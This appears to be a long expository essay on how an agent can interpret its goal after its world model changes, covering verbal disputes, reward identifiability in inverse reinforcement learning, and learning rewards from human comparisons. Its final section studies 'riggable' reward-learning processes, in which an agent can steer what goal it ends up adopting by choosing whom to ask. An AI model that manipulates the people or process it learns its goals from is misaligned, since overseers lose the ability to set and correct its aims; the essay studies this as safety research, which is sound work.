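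The chemists could answer it only because of how people had been using the word. If the owner of the tank had used "water" for any clear, drinkable liquid, XYZ would count, whatever its composition. Her usage may not settle every case. In heavy water, each hydrogen atom has an extra neutron, which makes the liquid about 11% denser and raises its freezing point to nearly 4°C. If she meant "the same kind of stuff" but never thought about how similar it had to be, knowing about the neutrons doesn't determine whether heavy water belongs in her tank. The diamond made of carbon-14 raises the same difficulty.

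Chinese craftsmen had carved jade for thousands of years when large quantities of a similar stone began to arrive from Burma in the eighteenth century. In 1863, the French chemist Alexis Damour showed that the name "jade" covered two minerals. The traditional stone, nephrite, is a silicate of calcium and magnesium, while the Burmese stone, jadeite, is a silicate of sodium and aluminium. In *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change* (2004), the philosopher Joseph LaPorte argues that Chinese speakers had recognised the new stone as different and counted it as jade anyway. In his view, their earlier use of the word made neither including nor excluding the new stone correct, so they decided rather than discovered that jadeite was jade.

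Suppose a collector in 1700 wants to own as much jade as possible and has only ever seen nephrite. A century later, her heirs want to carry out her wishes and can afford either one kilogram of nephrite or two of jadeite. They agree about the weight, colour, hardness and composition of both stones, and they agree that she never considered whether a second mineral might count as jade. If LaPorte is right, they have no fact left to find, and chemical analysis would only describe the two options more exactly.

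A follower of Putnam could reply that the collector's word applied only to stones with the same underlying nature as her samples. On this view, jadeite was never jade in her sense, and later speakers changed what the word meant. But it would be surprising if speakers who meant this accepted a stone they knew to be different. LaPorte's account explains their behaviour better. It also suggests that the contrast between water and jade has little to do with chemistry, since chemists discovered the composition of both. The contrast depends on whether earlier speakers' use of the word had already settled how to apply it after such a discovery.

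If the heirs waited, they would eventually learn that everyone uses "jade" for both minerals. But this is a fact about later speakers, and it is relevant to the collector's goal only if she wanted to own whatever people would one day call jade.

### A goal that depends on mass

Newtonian "mass" shows most clearly how two readings can agree about every observation. Its two successors in relativity are proper mass, also called rest mass, and relativistic mass, which depends on speed as follows:

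$$m_{rel}=\frac{m_0}{\sqrt{1-v^2/c^2}}$$

Here $m_0$ is the rest mass, $v$ is the body's speed and $c$ is the speed of light. Newtonians believed that a body's mass is the same for every observer, which is true only of rest mass. They also believed that momentum equals mass times velocity, which is true only of relativistic mass. Field argues for indeterminacy on the grounds that each quantity makes one of these central beliefs true and the other false.

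Suppose an agent with a Newtonian world model has the goal of always preferring the option with more mass. After learning about relativity, it has to choose between a 1.2 kg body at rest and a body with a rest mass of 1 kg moving at 0.6 times the speed of light. The moving body's relativistic mass is $1/\sqrt{1-0.6^2} = 1/0.8 = 1.25$ kg.

| | Body at rest | Moving body | Preferred body |
|---|---|---|---|
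| Rest mass | 1.2 kg | 1 kg | The one at rest |
| Relativistic mass | 1.2 kg | 1.25 kg | The moving one |

The two readings rank the bodies in opposite orders, yet they agree about every measurement. On both readings, the moving body will balance a 1 kg weight if someone stops it and puts it on a scale. On both, it will deliver the same momentum to anything it hits. A physicist can write the laws of motion in terms of either quantity and will make the same predictions. In other words, for every possible observation $e$,

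$$P(e\mid\text{rest mass is meant})=P(e\mid\text{relativistic mass is meant})$$

as long as $e$ is an observation of the bodies and not of whoever set the goal. The readings are then observationally equivalent with respect to the bodies. Like the thermometer in the corridor, experiments on them will never change the probability that an agent gives to either reading.

Experiments can still show whether the conceptual question affects the agent's choice, though they can't answer it. If the agent doesn't know how fast the second body is moving, it should find out. That body's relativistic mass exceeds 1.2 kg only if it moves faster than about 0.55 times the speed of light. At any lower speed, the body at rest has more mass on both readings, so the agent can choose it without knowing what "mass" meant in its goal.

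Banning the word "mass" gives the same result as comparing the predictions. Two people who favour different bodies can agree about both bodies' rest masses and relativistic masses, and about how each quantity behaves. If Field is right, they can also agree about everything Newtonians said and did. Most physicists today use "mass" to mean rest mass, but this convention came later, like the modern use of "jade". The convention would settle the matter only for an agent whose goal was to maximise whatever physicists call "mass".

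### Quine's objection

Quine denied that a sharp line separates questions of fact from questions of meaning. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), he argued that people test groups of beliefs against experience, rather than single beliefs. When a prediction fails, they can give up any of several beliefs, so no belief is completely safe from revision, even one that looks like a definition. Suppose a physicist stops believing that momentum is mass times velocity. Has she learned something new about mass, or has she started to use the word differently? Quine thought such questions often have no good answer. If he was right, a test that sorts questions into factual and conceptual ones appears to assume a distinction that doesn't exist.

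Quine made a similar complaint about Carnap's internal and external questions. Bird (2003) writes in *Carnap's internal and external questions* that most philosophers think Carnap's distinctions were refuted long ago, largely because of Quine, but he argues that Carnap's central points survive.

The scrutability framework can be attacked in the same way. The strongest form of Chalmers's thesis is that an ideal reasoner can know a priori, without relying on experience, what follows from the basic truths. Polger, in a review of the book, expects anyone who doubts that there are a priori truths to be sceptical of the whole project. But the full-information test doesn't need the strongest form. The test is only whether people who agree on the facts could still disagree about the goal, and a follower of Quine can apply it whatever she thinks about how people know what follows from what.

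Chalmers defends the elimination test with a similar reply. Quine attacked the idea that some sentences are true purely because of what they mean. The test can work without such sentences because it relies on a weaker relation, which Chalmers calls translucency. Roughly, a sentence is translucent with respect to a set of other sentences if competent speakers who agree on all the others can disagree about it only verbally. For example, two people might agree about an object's wheels, engine, history and use but disagree about whether it is a car. Their disagreement is verbal, even if nobody can define "car" and every belief about cars is open to revision.

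On Quine's view, observation can still bear on the choice between readings in one way. Suppose physicists discovered that rest mass explains far more than anyone had realised, and that relativistic mass was only ever a convenience in calculations. Someone who sees her goals as part of the same web as her other beliefs might take this as a reason to read "more mass" as "more rest mass". This seems a sensible way to revise a goal, but it relies on a principle, such as that a goal should attach to whichever successor quantity explains the most. The discovery won't help an agent that rejects the principle, and an agent can consider now whether it accepts it. If it does, it has found a question of fact that bears on its choice, and waiting for the physicists may be worthwhile.

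### When a conceptual question hides a fact

A question can also look conceptual only because nobody has found the relevant fact. Chalmers gives a version of the squirrel example in which both parties use "go round" to mean whatever their community means by it. If the community uses the phrase in only one sense, only one party is right, and a survey of local speakers could show which, even though the dispute is still about words.

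Field's argument about mass concerns Newtonians as a group, and a particular person may well have had more definite aims. A dealer who wanted more mass because she sold gold by the kilogram would have had no use for a bar that counted as heavier merely because it was moving. An engineer who tested armour against projectiles might have cared about how hard a body hits at a given speed, which fits relativistic mass better. Both could have had these aims without knowing about relativity. So before an agent concludes that its goal doesn't determine which quantity to maximise, it should find out as much as it can about the person who set the goal.

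The elimination test can go wrong in both directions. It suggests that a dispute is verbal when the parties fail to find any other disagreement, but they may not have looked hard enough. *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited* warns that a charge of mere verbalness against a philosophical debate carries a heavy burden of proof, since philosophers tend to choose their words carefully. Vermeulen (2018), in *Verbal Disputes and the Varieties of Verbalness*, argues that accounts like Chalmers's, which focus on the meaning of the disputed sentence, also miss some merely verbal disputes. For an agent about to do something irreversible, overlooking a fact it could have discovered is usually worse than searching a little longer for one that doesn't exist.

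Chalmers makes an exception for some basic words. Suppose two people agree about the consequences of an act and the intentions behind it, but disagree about whether it is right. If they stop using "right", they can restate their disagreement using "ought". If they also stop using "ought", they soon run out of words to state it. Chalmers thinks it would be hasty to conclude that they were only arguing about words. They may have reached what he calls bedrock, a genuine disagreement that nobody can put in more basic terms.

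Chalmers regards consciousness as another likely example. An agent that aims to prevent suffering might know everything about the brains and behaviour of mice and still be unsure whether mice have experiences. Chalmers thinks this is a further question with a real answer. The philosopher Daniel Dennett thinks that once we know how the mouse's brain works and what it enables the mouse to do, any remaining question is empty. The elimination test can't decide between them, because both expect the parties to be unable to restate their disagreement in other words.

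This limits the test for goals about suffering or what is right, but it shouldn't cause much trouble for squares, jade or mass. Chalmers doubts that many words are bedrock, and it would be strange to claim that two minerals could be alike in every other way that matters to the dispute while only one of them was jade.

### Answers that thinking can find

A conceptual question can have an answer even though no observation would reveal it. Chalmers imagines someone who believes that every false statement is a lie. She hears that Sue said something false but believed it was true, and concludes that Sue lied. After thinking about what lying is, she changes her mind without learning anything new about Sue. She already knew how to use the word "lie" but had described her own usage badly.

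Thinking can also do more than clarify one's own words. Mathematicians used limits long before they had a precise definition, and Chalmers counts the definition as substantive progress because it is useful, for example in defining continuous functions. He allows that moral truths may be similar. A perfect reasoner might work them out from the non-moral facts, even though people who agree on those facts can have a genuine moral disagreement. In *Constructing the World*, he claims that moral truths are scrutable on every plausible view of what morality is, but Hunt (2020) disputes his argument in *Unscrutable Morality*.

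The agent that wants more mass can make some progress by thinking. Relativistic mass depends on the observer's motion. To an observer travelling with the 1 kg body, the 1.2 kg body is moving at 0.6 of the speed of light and has a relativistic mass of 1.2 × 1.25 = 1.5 kg.

| Observer | Relativistic mass of the 1.2 kg body | Relativistic mass of the 1 kg body |
|---|---|---|
| At rest beside the 1.2 kg body | 1.2 kg | 1.25 kg |
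| Travelling with the 1 kg body | 1.5 kg | 1 kg |

On the relativistic reading, the goal doesn't determine which body to prefer until someone specifies an observer. The old goal didn't include one because Newtonians thought all observers would agree. This is a fairly good argument for reading the goal in terms of rest mass. The agent found this argument using physics it already accepted, without an experiment.

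The argument isn't conclusive, because reading "mass" as rest mass also leaves some cases undecided. Suppose a very light box contains two 1 kg bodies moving in opposite directions at 0.6 of the speed of light. Their rest masses add up to 2 kg, but the contents as a whole have a rest mass of 2.5 kg, which is what a scale would show. If the agent has to choose between the box and a solid 2.2 kg lump, it must decide whether to count the parts or the whole. Reading "mass" as relativistic mass avoids this problem, because the bodies' relativistic masses, measured by someone at rest beside the box, add up to 2.5 kg. Newtonians assumed that mass is the same for every observer and that the mass of a whole is the sum of the masses of its parts. Neither rest mass nor relativistic mass has both properties, so the agent has to consider which property its goal depended on more.

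Further thought might settle this, or different agents might reach different answers after careful thought. Either way, the agent has a reason to delay an irreversible choice while it is still finding new arguments, even if it has nothing left to measure.

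## What an agent's past choices can reveal about its goal

When an agent has nothing left to measure in its surroundings, it can still study past choices for evidence of what the robot's designer wants or what the robot itself was disposed to do. Economists and computer scientists regularly infer goals from behaviour, and they have worked out fairly precisely how much of a goal behaviour can reveal.

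### Why a thousand walks may add nothing

Suppose an observer watches the robot walk to square 3 of the old corridor a thousand times. She starts with three hypotheses about its goal, each with probability 1/3: "third from the left", "second from the right" and "at the right end". The first few walks rule out the right end, so the other two rise to 1/2 each and stay there for the remaining walks.

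This follows from Bayes' theorem, which gives the odds between two hypotheses after an observation $e$:

$$\frac{P(h_1\mid e)}{P(h_2\mid e)}=\frac{P(h_1)}{P(h_2)}\times\frac{P(e\mid h_1)}{P(e\mid h_2)}$$

If the hypotheses are observationally equivalent, the last factor is always 1, so no amount of data changes the odds. Both probabilities can still rise or fall together, as they did when the observer ruled out the right end.

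One choice in a five-square corridor can provide evidence for one goal over the other, which the walks could not. Suppose a robot with either goal stops on its goal square 90% of the time and on the rival square 10% of the time. If it stops on square 4, even odds become 9 to 1 in favour of "second from the right".

But the robot must know about the fifth square when it chooses. If it still believes there are four squares, where it stops will depend only on where it starts, so the observer will learn nothing about its goal. From the left wall, it will take two steps and stop on new square 3. From the right wall, it will take one step and stop on new square 4.

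An agent in an ontological crisis has no record of such choices, because it has just discovered the fifth square and has not yet acted on a settled reading. It can't create one by picking a square and studying its own choice. If it picks square 4 by tossing a coin, for example, it learns only how the coin landed. Its designer may have a longer record. If she used to park other robots in corridors of five and six squares, and always left them second from the right, the robot could learn a lot from her old logbooks even if it couldn't ask her.

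### Inverse reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, and someone has to supply the reward function. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, is the problem of inferring the reward function from behaviour. Economists have long studied almost the same problem, which they call dynamic discrete choice.

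*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes two cases in which researchers inferred people's preferences from their choices. In one, they used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16% to 24%. In the other, economists predicted the effects of cutting Denmark's tax on new cars. The tax had long been very high, so they had little data on how people behave when it is lower. They based their predictions on preferences inferred from people's choices under the high tax.

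Like the robot, the Danish economists had a record from one environment and needed an answer for another. But a car was the same thing before and after the tax cut, whereas the robot doesn't know what in the new corridor corresponds to old square 3.

In the standard model, an agent in state $s$ takes an action $a$, receives a reward $r(s,a)$ and moves to a new state $s'$. It counts a reward $t$ steps away at $\beta^t$ times its face value, where $\beta$ is between 0 and 1. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the total value of taking action $a$ now and following its usual policy afterwards. The agent chooses $a$ with probability

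$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{b}e^{Q(s,b)}}$$

Researchers call an agent noisily rational if it usually takes the best action and makes mistakes more often when the options are close in value.

Economists explain the noise by assuming that the agent always does what it likes best, but that its tastes vary from moment to moment in ways the observer can't see. Computer scientists assume instead that the agent gets a small bonus for acting unpredictably. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that, with suitable scaling, the two accounts give the same probability to every sequence of choices. They are observationally equivalent, so no amount of behaviour could show which is right. Rawat and Rust point out that it is unclear why people would care how unpredictable they are, but this argument is based on economic theory rather than on the agent's choices.

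A quantity is identifiable from a given kind of data if unlimited data of that kind would determine it. Without further assumptions, an agent's reward function is not identifiable from its behaviour in a single environment. How much this matters depends on which reward functions remain consistent with that behaviour.

### Changing the scale

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to each, doesn't change which outcomes the agent prefers. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) call this ambiguity unproblematic.

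That is nearly right, but *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, adds two conditions. The first is that the noise must scale with the rewards. In the formula above, an action worth 1 more than its rival is about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen. If we double all the rewards, it becomes about 7.4 times as likely, so the doubled rewards fit the same behaviour only if we also double the noise.

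The other condition is that the agent can't affect how long the task lasts. Suppose anchoring on the correct square is worth 10 and ends the task, and every other step is worth nothing. The robot should anchor as soon as it can. Now add 2 to every step, including the last. With $\beta=0.9$, a robot on the correct square gets 12 by anchoring at once but 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20 by wandering forever, so adding the constant makes it best never to anchor.

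The scale of the rewards also matters when an agent averages over several interpretations of its values, because it must know how a unit of reward under one compares with a unit under another. Behaviour alone can't settle this if an observer can explain the same choices equally well by assuming larger rewards and noisier decisions.

### Potential shaping

A more serious ambiguity comes from rewards that cancel out along the way. Choose any function $\Phi$ that gives each state a number, called its potential, and change the reward as follows:

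$$r'(s,a)=r(s,a)+\beta\,E[\Phi(s')]-\Phi(s)$$

The agent gains the discounted potential of each state it enters and loses the same amount when it leaves. Over a long path, these gains and losses cancel, leaving only the potential of the starting state, which the agent can't change. The new reward function therefore leads to the same behaviour.

Suppose the robot can also stay where it is, and gets a reward of 1 for each step it stays on old square 3. Let $\beta$ be 0.9, and let $\Phi$ be 10 on square 4 and 0 elsewhere.

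| Action in the old corridor | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay on square 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Step right from square 3 | 0 | 9 |
| Stay on square 4, or step into the wall there | 0 | −1 |
| Step left from square 4 | 0 | −10 |
| Anything else | 0 | 0 |

If the robot steps right onto square 4, steps back and then stays on square 3, it gets 9 − 9 + 8.1 = 8.1 under the shaped rewards, the same as under the original ones. Staying on square 3 throughout is worth 10 under both, so staying is still better, even though the shaped rewards seem to show a strong preference for stepping onto square 4.

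Now suppose someone shuts a door between squares 3 and 4, so that a step right from square 3 leaves the robot where it is. With the original rewards, it should stay put as before. With the shaped rewards, it gets 9 each time it walks into the door and never incurs the penalty for leaving square 4, so it should keep walking into the door forever. The two reward functions, which were equivalent in the open corridor, now lead to different behaviour.

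For noisily rational agents in a known environment, potential shaping is the only ambiguity of this kind. Kang credits the result to Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar, who proved it for economic models in 2002, and to Haoyang Cao and colleagues, who stated it for inverse reinforcement learning in 2021. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula for every reward function consistent with a given policy. For any choice of state values, the formula returns the one reward function that produces those values and makes the observed policy optimal.

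Cao and colleagues also showed that observing the agent in a second environment can remove the ambiguity if the two environments differ enough, because the shaping terms have to cancel in both. If the observer sees what the robot does with the door shut as well as open, she can rule out any $\Phi$ that differs between squares 3 and 4. She still can't rule out one that differs between squares 1 and 2, because nothing changed there. If she also watches the robot with doors shut between all the squares, she can rule out every $\Phi$ that isn't constant, so she knows the reward function up to a constant.

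Without a second environment, an observer has to assume something about the reward. Magnac and Thesmar assumed that the reward for one action in each state is already known. In John Rust's study of bus engines, for example, that action is replacing the engine. The assumption determines the other rewards, but the observer can't check it against behaviour. If she wrongly assumed that staying still is worth 0 on every square, she would conclude that the robot gets 9 for entering square 3 and loses 10 for leaving it. She would still predict every move correctly in the current layout, but not once someone shut a door.

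*Efficient Reward Identification* instead considers assumptions about the form of the reward function, such as that most of its entries are zero. In the table, that assumption favours the original rewards, which have one non-zero entry, over the shaped ones, which have five. But it would not distinguish between the two readings of the robot's goal, since each rewards staying on exactly one square of the new corridor.

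The robot's main difficulty remains even without shaping. Suppose an observer knows that the robot's reward depends only on which square it is on. This rules out potential shaping with a non-constant $\Phi$, which would make some reward in the corridor depend on the direction of movement too. The old corridor alone then determines the rewards of its four squares, up to a constant. But the observer can know the old goal perfectly and still not know where the robot should go when there are five squares, because both readings give the same rewards to the old four.

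In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) extend the identifiability results to environments with infinitely many states. Besides shaping, they have to allow for arbitrary changes to the reward in situations the agent never encounters. The robot's two readings differ in such situations, because the old corridor had no square that matched either candidate in its distance from both walls.

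The result about two environments has a related limit, because it assumes the same reward function applies in both. The observer must therefore already know which states in one environment correspond to which in the other. That is easy for a corridor with a door that opens and shuts. When the agent has replaced its world model, the correspondence itself is in dispute, so the observer must first write each interpretation as a reward function in the new model. She can then test these reward functions against choices the agent has made using that model, if there are any.

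### Agents that make mistakes

All of this assumes that the observer knows how the agent turns its goal into actions. People forget things, give in to temptation and misjudge probabilities, and these errors are systematic, so treating them as random noise doesn't capture them. An observer who doesn't know which errors an agent makes has to infer them as well as the goal.

Armstrong and Mindermann divide an agent into a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which takes in a reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill and biases. A pair $(p,R)$ is compatible with the observed policy $\pi$ if $p(R)=\pi$.

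They prove that for every policy $\pi$ and every reward function, some planner makes the two compatible. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the rewards and always return $\pi$. Behaviour alone therefore doesn't rule out any reward function.

They describe three degenerate pairs that fit any agent. Applied to the robot, they look like this.

| Planner | Reward function | What the robot would be like |
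|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: returns the same policy for any rewards | 0 for everything | It wants nothing and goes to square 3 anyway |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the agent does, 0 for anything else | It wants to make each of its moves for its own sake |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the agent does, 0 for anything else | It hates each of its moves and always does what it hates most |

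More observation won't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation. This makes the problem worse than potential shaping.

Doubt about the robot's reliability also weakens the evidence from the five-square corridor. When the robot stopped on square 4, the odds moved to 9 to 1 because the observer assumed it would reach the square it wanted 90% of the time. But it may have wanted to be third from the left and may miscount in long corridors. If the observer thought the robot was equally likely to get such choices right 90% of the time or only 10% of the time, stopping on square 4 would have probability 0.5 under either goal, and the odds would not change.

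The robot's route is ambiguous for the same reason. A robot that always went to the right wall of the old corridor and stepped back may have wanted to be near that wall. Or it may have cared about its distance from the left wall and taken this route only because its planner could detect a wall more easily than it could count steps.

An agent that tries to serve an unknown reward function can do very badly. The regret of a policy $\pi$ is the value of the best policy for $R$ minus the value of $\pi$. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 that every policy has a regret of at least half the largest possible regret for some reward function:

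$$\max_{R}\,\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,R)\;\ge\;\tfrac{1}{2}\max_{\pi',R}\,\mathrm{Reg}(\pi',R)$$

For example, suppose a helper must put an object on one of two squares, each with an unknown value between −1 and 1. Its largest possible regret is 2, when it chooses a square worth −1 and the other is worth 1. If it tosses a fair coin, its worst-case expected regret is 1, half the maximum, and favouring either square would raise it. The bound covers only the worst case, so a helper with good reason to think some reward functions are much more likely than others can expect to do better.

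### Why simplicity doesn't help

When too many hypotheses fit the data, the usual remedy is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that generates them, and find that preferring the simplest pair doesn't solve the problem.

Applying a compatible pair's planner to its rewards produces the policy, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. A short program can build each of the degenerate pairs from the policy, so these pairs are about as simple as any compatible pair can be.

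Simplicity also fails to distinguish a goal from its opposite. If a competent planner paired with a reward function fits the behaviour, so does a planner that minimises its rewards, paired with the same rewards with the signs reversed. The programs for the two pairs differ only slightly in length. By this measure, a robot that wants to be on square 3 is hardly simpler than one that most wants to avoid square 3 but always acts against its own goal.

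Program length depends on the programming language, and one could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann rule this out by considering only languages in which a few basic operations, such as reversing a sign, take little code. They also show that counting the program's running time makes little difference.

They also conjecture, but do not prove, that sensible explanations of human behaviour are more complex than the degenerate ones. Their argument is that a real explanation needs a lot of detail. For example, irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, so a complete account of someone's planner would have to include such differences. This is plausible for people but less so for simple machines. If the designer wrote a short program that sends the robot to whichever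 square it is given, the sensible explanation of the robot may be about as simple as the degenerate ones. Choosing the simplest explanation would then not identify the robot's goal.

### What could justify an assumption about rationality

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers must add normative assumptions about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Observers can't derive these assumptions from observation, a limit that Armstrong and Mindermann compare with David Hume's claim that one can't derive what ought to be from what is. People must already make such assumptions, since they constantly judge what others want and where others go wrong, and their judgements often agree.

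People's agreement on an answer is some support for it, but they may share a mistake, and they don't always agree. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about the Allais paradox, a set of choices between gambles in which common preferences conflict with expected utility theory. People differed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

The meaning of the word "goal" gives a better reason to reject the strangest explanations. If a robot went to square 3 whenever it could, avoided every obstacle on the way and returned whenever someone moved it, it would be odd to say that it wanted to be anywhere else. People recognise goals by roughly this kind of behaviour. This argument rules out the anti-greedy planner, but not the hypothesis that the robot miscounts in long corridors, because an agent with an ordinary goal can miscount.

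To account for ordinary mistakes, observers need evidence about the particular agent. They could give the robot tasks where its goal is not in dispute. If it reliably stops third from the left when told to, in corridors of many lengths, miscounting becomes a poor explanation. They would still have to assume that it counts equally well when it pursues its own goal, but this is a much weaker assumption than assuming it never makes mistakes.

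One can also look inside the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine that Alice is playing poker with Bob and holds a very strong hand, which only a pair of tens could beat. Bob seems confident, and Alice calls his bet instead of folding. She may want to win his money and think, based on the cards, that he probably can't beat her. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, based on his manner, that he will win. The two goals are opposites, but both lead her to call.

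If Alice is a computer program, reading its code could settle the matter. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call when it is above a half. The other would estimate that chance from Bob's behaviour and call when it is below a half. But to tell them apart, we must correctly identify what the variables in the code stand for. This might be easy if the program's designer kept good notes, but the corresponding parts of a human brain are much harder to find.

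We might also inspect the robot's code and find that it stores only "square 3". We would then fully know its planner and its old rewards, but the two readings would still fit the evidence equally well.

An observer who assumes the wrong decision model for an agent gets no warning. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that the calculation still returns a well-defined reward function, but it need not be the agent's own. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* warns that if the observer's world model omits relevant states, the inferred rewards can also reflect the agent's beliefs and constraints. For instance, an observer who doesn't know that a bridge is closed may conclude that commuters dislike crossing it.

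### Settling for less than the whole reward function

*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) considers games in which one player responds to another and an observer tries to infer the responding player's rewards. The observer learns only how that player's actions compare with one another, so three possible actions give two independent comparisons. These can't determine three or more unknown weights in the reward function, though an agent doesn't always need the whole function.

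The paper therefore has the weaker aim of finding rewards that lead to approximately the same responses as the true ones. Even this can be impossible if the observer has seen only one fixed pair of strategies, because a reward function that fits those strategies may lead to the wrong responses when the first player does something new.

The same aim makes sense for the robot. If the same square is best under every reward function that fits its designer's past choices, the robot can act without knowing which function is correct. It has to keep gathering evidence only if the functions differ on the best next choice, as its two readings do.

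### What comparisons leave out

Much of the evidence about people's preferences consists of comparisons, in which someone sees two options and picks one. AI developers use millions of these comparisons to train reward models. The standard method, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each option a score and assumes that the log odds of choosing one over another equal the difference between their scores. If people split evenly between two options, the model scores the options as equally good.

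Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, points out that people may also split evenly because an important difference is hard to notice. An answer can be fluent and subtly wrong, for example. In Xing's model, the log odds of choosing option $i$ over option $j$ are

$$\ell_{ij}=d_{ij}+w_{ij}\,(v_i-v_j)$$

Here $v_i$ and $v_j$ are the values the person would give the options after considering everything relevant. The attention weight $w_{ij}$, which can't be negative, measures how much of the difference she notices. The default $d_{ij}$ covers everything else that pushes her towards one option, such as its format or its place in the list.

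Xing proves that comparisons alone cannot separate values, attention weights and defaults. For any values and attention weights, setting each default to $\ell_{ij}-w_{ij}(v_i-v_j)$ makes the model fit the observed choices exactly. Suppose the designer's colleagues choose square 3 over square 4 in 60% of comparisons, a log odds of about 0.405. All of the following explanations fit.

| Value of square 3 minus value of square 4 | Attention | Default towards square 3 | Log odds |
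|---|---|---|---|
| 0.405 | 1 | 0 | 0.405 |
| 4.05 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.405 |
| −2 | 0.5 | 1.405 | 0.405 |

On the last line, the colleagues would prefer square 4 if they thought about it properly, but something, perhaps the order of the options, pushes them towards square 3. Collecting more comparisons would only make the 60% estimate more precise.

If there are no defaults, the majority choice in each pair shows which option is better, but not by how much. The standard method can still rank the options wrongly. In Xing's example, options A, B and C have true values of 2, 1 and 0, and in each pair, most people choose the better option. The log odds are 0.4 for A over B, 0.4 for A over C, and 2 for B over C, where the difference is especially easy to see. B beats C by so much that the best-fitting scores put B above A, even with unlimited data.

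Even when the other quantities are known, low attention also makes each choice less informative. The number of comparisons needed to learn which of two options is better grows with the inverse square of the attention weight. If people notice a tenth as much of a small difference, an observer needs about a hundred times as many comparisons, and if they notice none of it, no number of comparisons is enough.

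Xing looked for signs of this in 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from language models. If each model had a single score, the log odds around any loop of comparisons would add up to zero, apart from sampling noise. No set of scores could produce 4.2% of the pattern. Noise alone would make this share 2.5% on average, and would make it as large as 4.2% less than 1% of the time. This is decent evidence against a single score, but weaker evidence about attention. The votes combine many people and many questions, which could also make the log odds around a loop differ from zero, and the result weakened when Xing counted ties as half a win for each model.

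A second dataset suggests recording how long an agent takes to choose, as well as what it chooses. Twenty-five people made 31,854 judgements about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle, so the experimenters knew the right answers. Each choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer but only 0.0001 bits about how large the difference was. The time people took carried 0.035 bits about the size of the difference. People took an average of 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest.

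Xing proposes that people who collect comparisons also measure response times or the effort that goes into each answer, and test whether help with evaluating the options increases attention. Xing also suggests calculating what range of values remains possible if attention is known to lie within certain limits. These proposals are sensible because each adds information or an assumption that more choices of the same kind would not supply. But the evidence on response times comes from judgements about angles, and it is less clear how to interpret a delay when someone compares things she values. If the designer hesitated between squares 3 and 4, she might think them almost equally good, or she might be considering a five-square corridor for the first time.

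## Asking the people whose goal it is, and letting them reflect first

If the designer is still around, the robot can tell her about the fifth square and ask where to stand. She may make up her mind on the spot, though, and the robot discovers what its goal required only if she reports a view she already had.

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) turn this distinction into a formal test. They study agents that learn their reward function while acting to maximise it. Such an agent can affect what it learns and may have a reason to do so.

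### A child asks a parent

In their main example, a child can't decide whether to become a banker or a doctor and asks one parent, who always gives a definite answer. The child adopts whichever career the parent names. Banking is easier to succeed in, so the child gets a reward of 10 if its goal turns out to be banking and only 1 if it's medicine.

The child is following a reward-learning process, written $\rho$. This is a rule that gives each reward function $R$ a probability after a complete history $h$ of actions and observations. The process is uninfluenceable if beliefs about the world alone would produce the same probabilities:

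$$P(R\mid h,\rho)=\sum_{\mu}P(R\mid\eta,\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h,\xi)$$

$\mu$ is a possible environment, which specifies how the world would respond to anything the child might do, including what each parent would say. $\xi$ is the child's prior beliefs about environments. $\eta$ gives the probability of each reward function in each environment, and it doesn't depend on the child's actions. So the environment determines which goal is correct, or at least how probable each goal is, and the child's history matters only as evidence about which environment it is in.

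A process is unriggable if the child can't change, on average, what it will end up wanting. Let $e_\rho(h)=\sum_R P(R\mid h,\rho)\,R$ be the average of the reward functions, weighted by their probabilities after history $h$. The process is unriggable if, from any point $h_m$ the child might have reached, the expected value of this average is the same for every policy $\pi$:

$$\sum_{h}P(h\mid h_m,\pi,\xi)\,e_\rho(h)\quad\text{does not depend on }\pi$$

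Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. The child's probability for an environment will rise or fall as the child learns, but its expected later value equals its present one, whatever the child plans to do. If the probabilities of the reward functions depend only on those of the environments, the child can't change the expected later probability of any reward function either.

Whether the child's rule has these properties depends on what it believes about its parents.

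| What the child believes beforehand | If it asks its mother | If it asks its father | The process is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, with an even chance of either career | Banker or doctor, equally likely | The same answer she would give | Uninfluenceable |
| The parents answer independently, each with an even chance | Banker or doctor, equally likely | Banker or doctor, equally likely | Unriggable but influenceable |
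| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | Banker | Doctor | Riggable |

With independent parents, the child has an even chance of either goal whichever parent it asks, so the process is unriggable. But it isn't uninfluenceable, because of the environment in which the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". If the child asks its mother and hears "banker", it becomes certain that banking is correct. This environment is still possible at that point, so $\eta$ must make banking certain in it. If the child instead asks its father and hears "doctor", the same reasoning requires $\eta$ to make medicine certain in that environment, and it can't do both.

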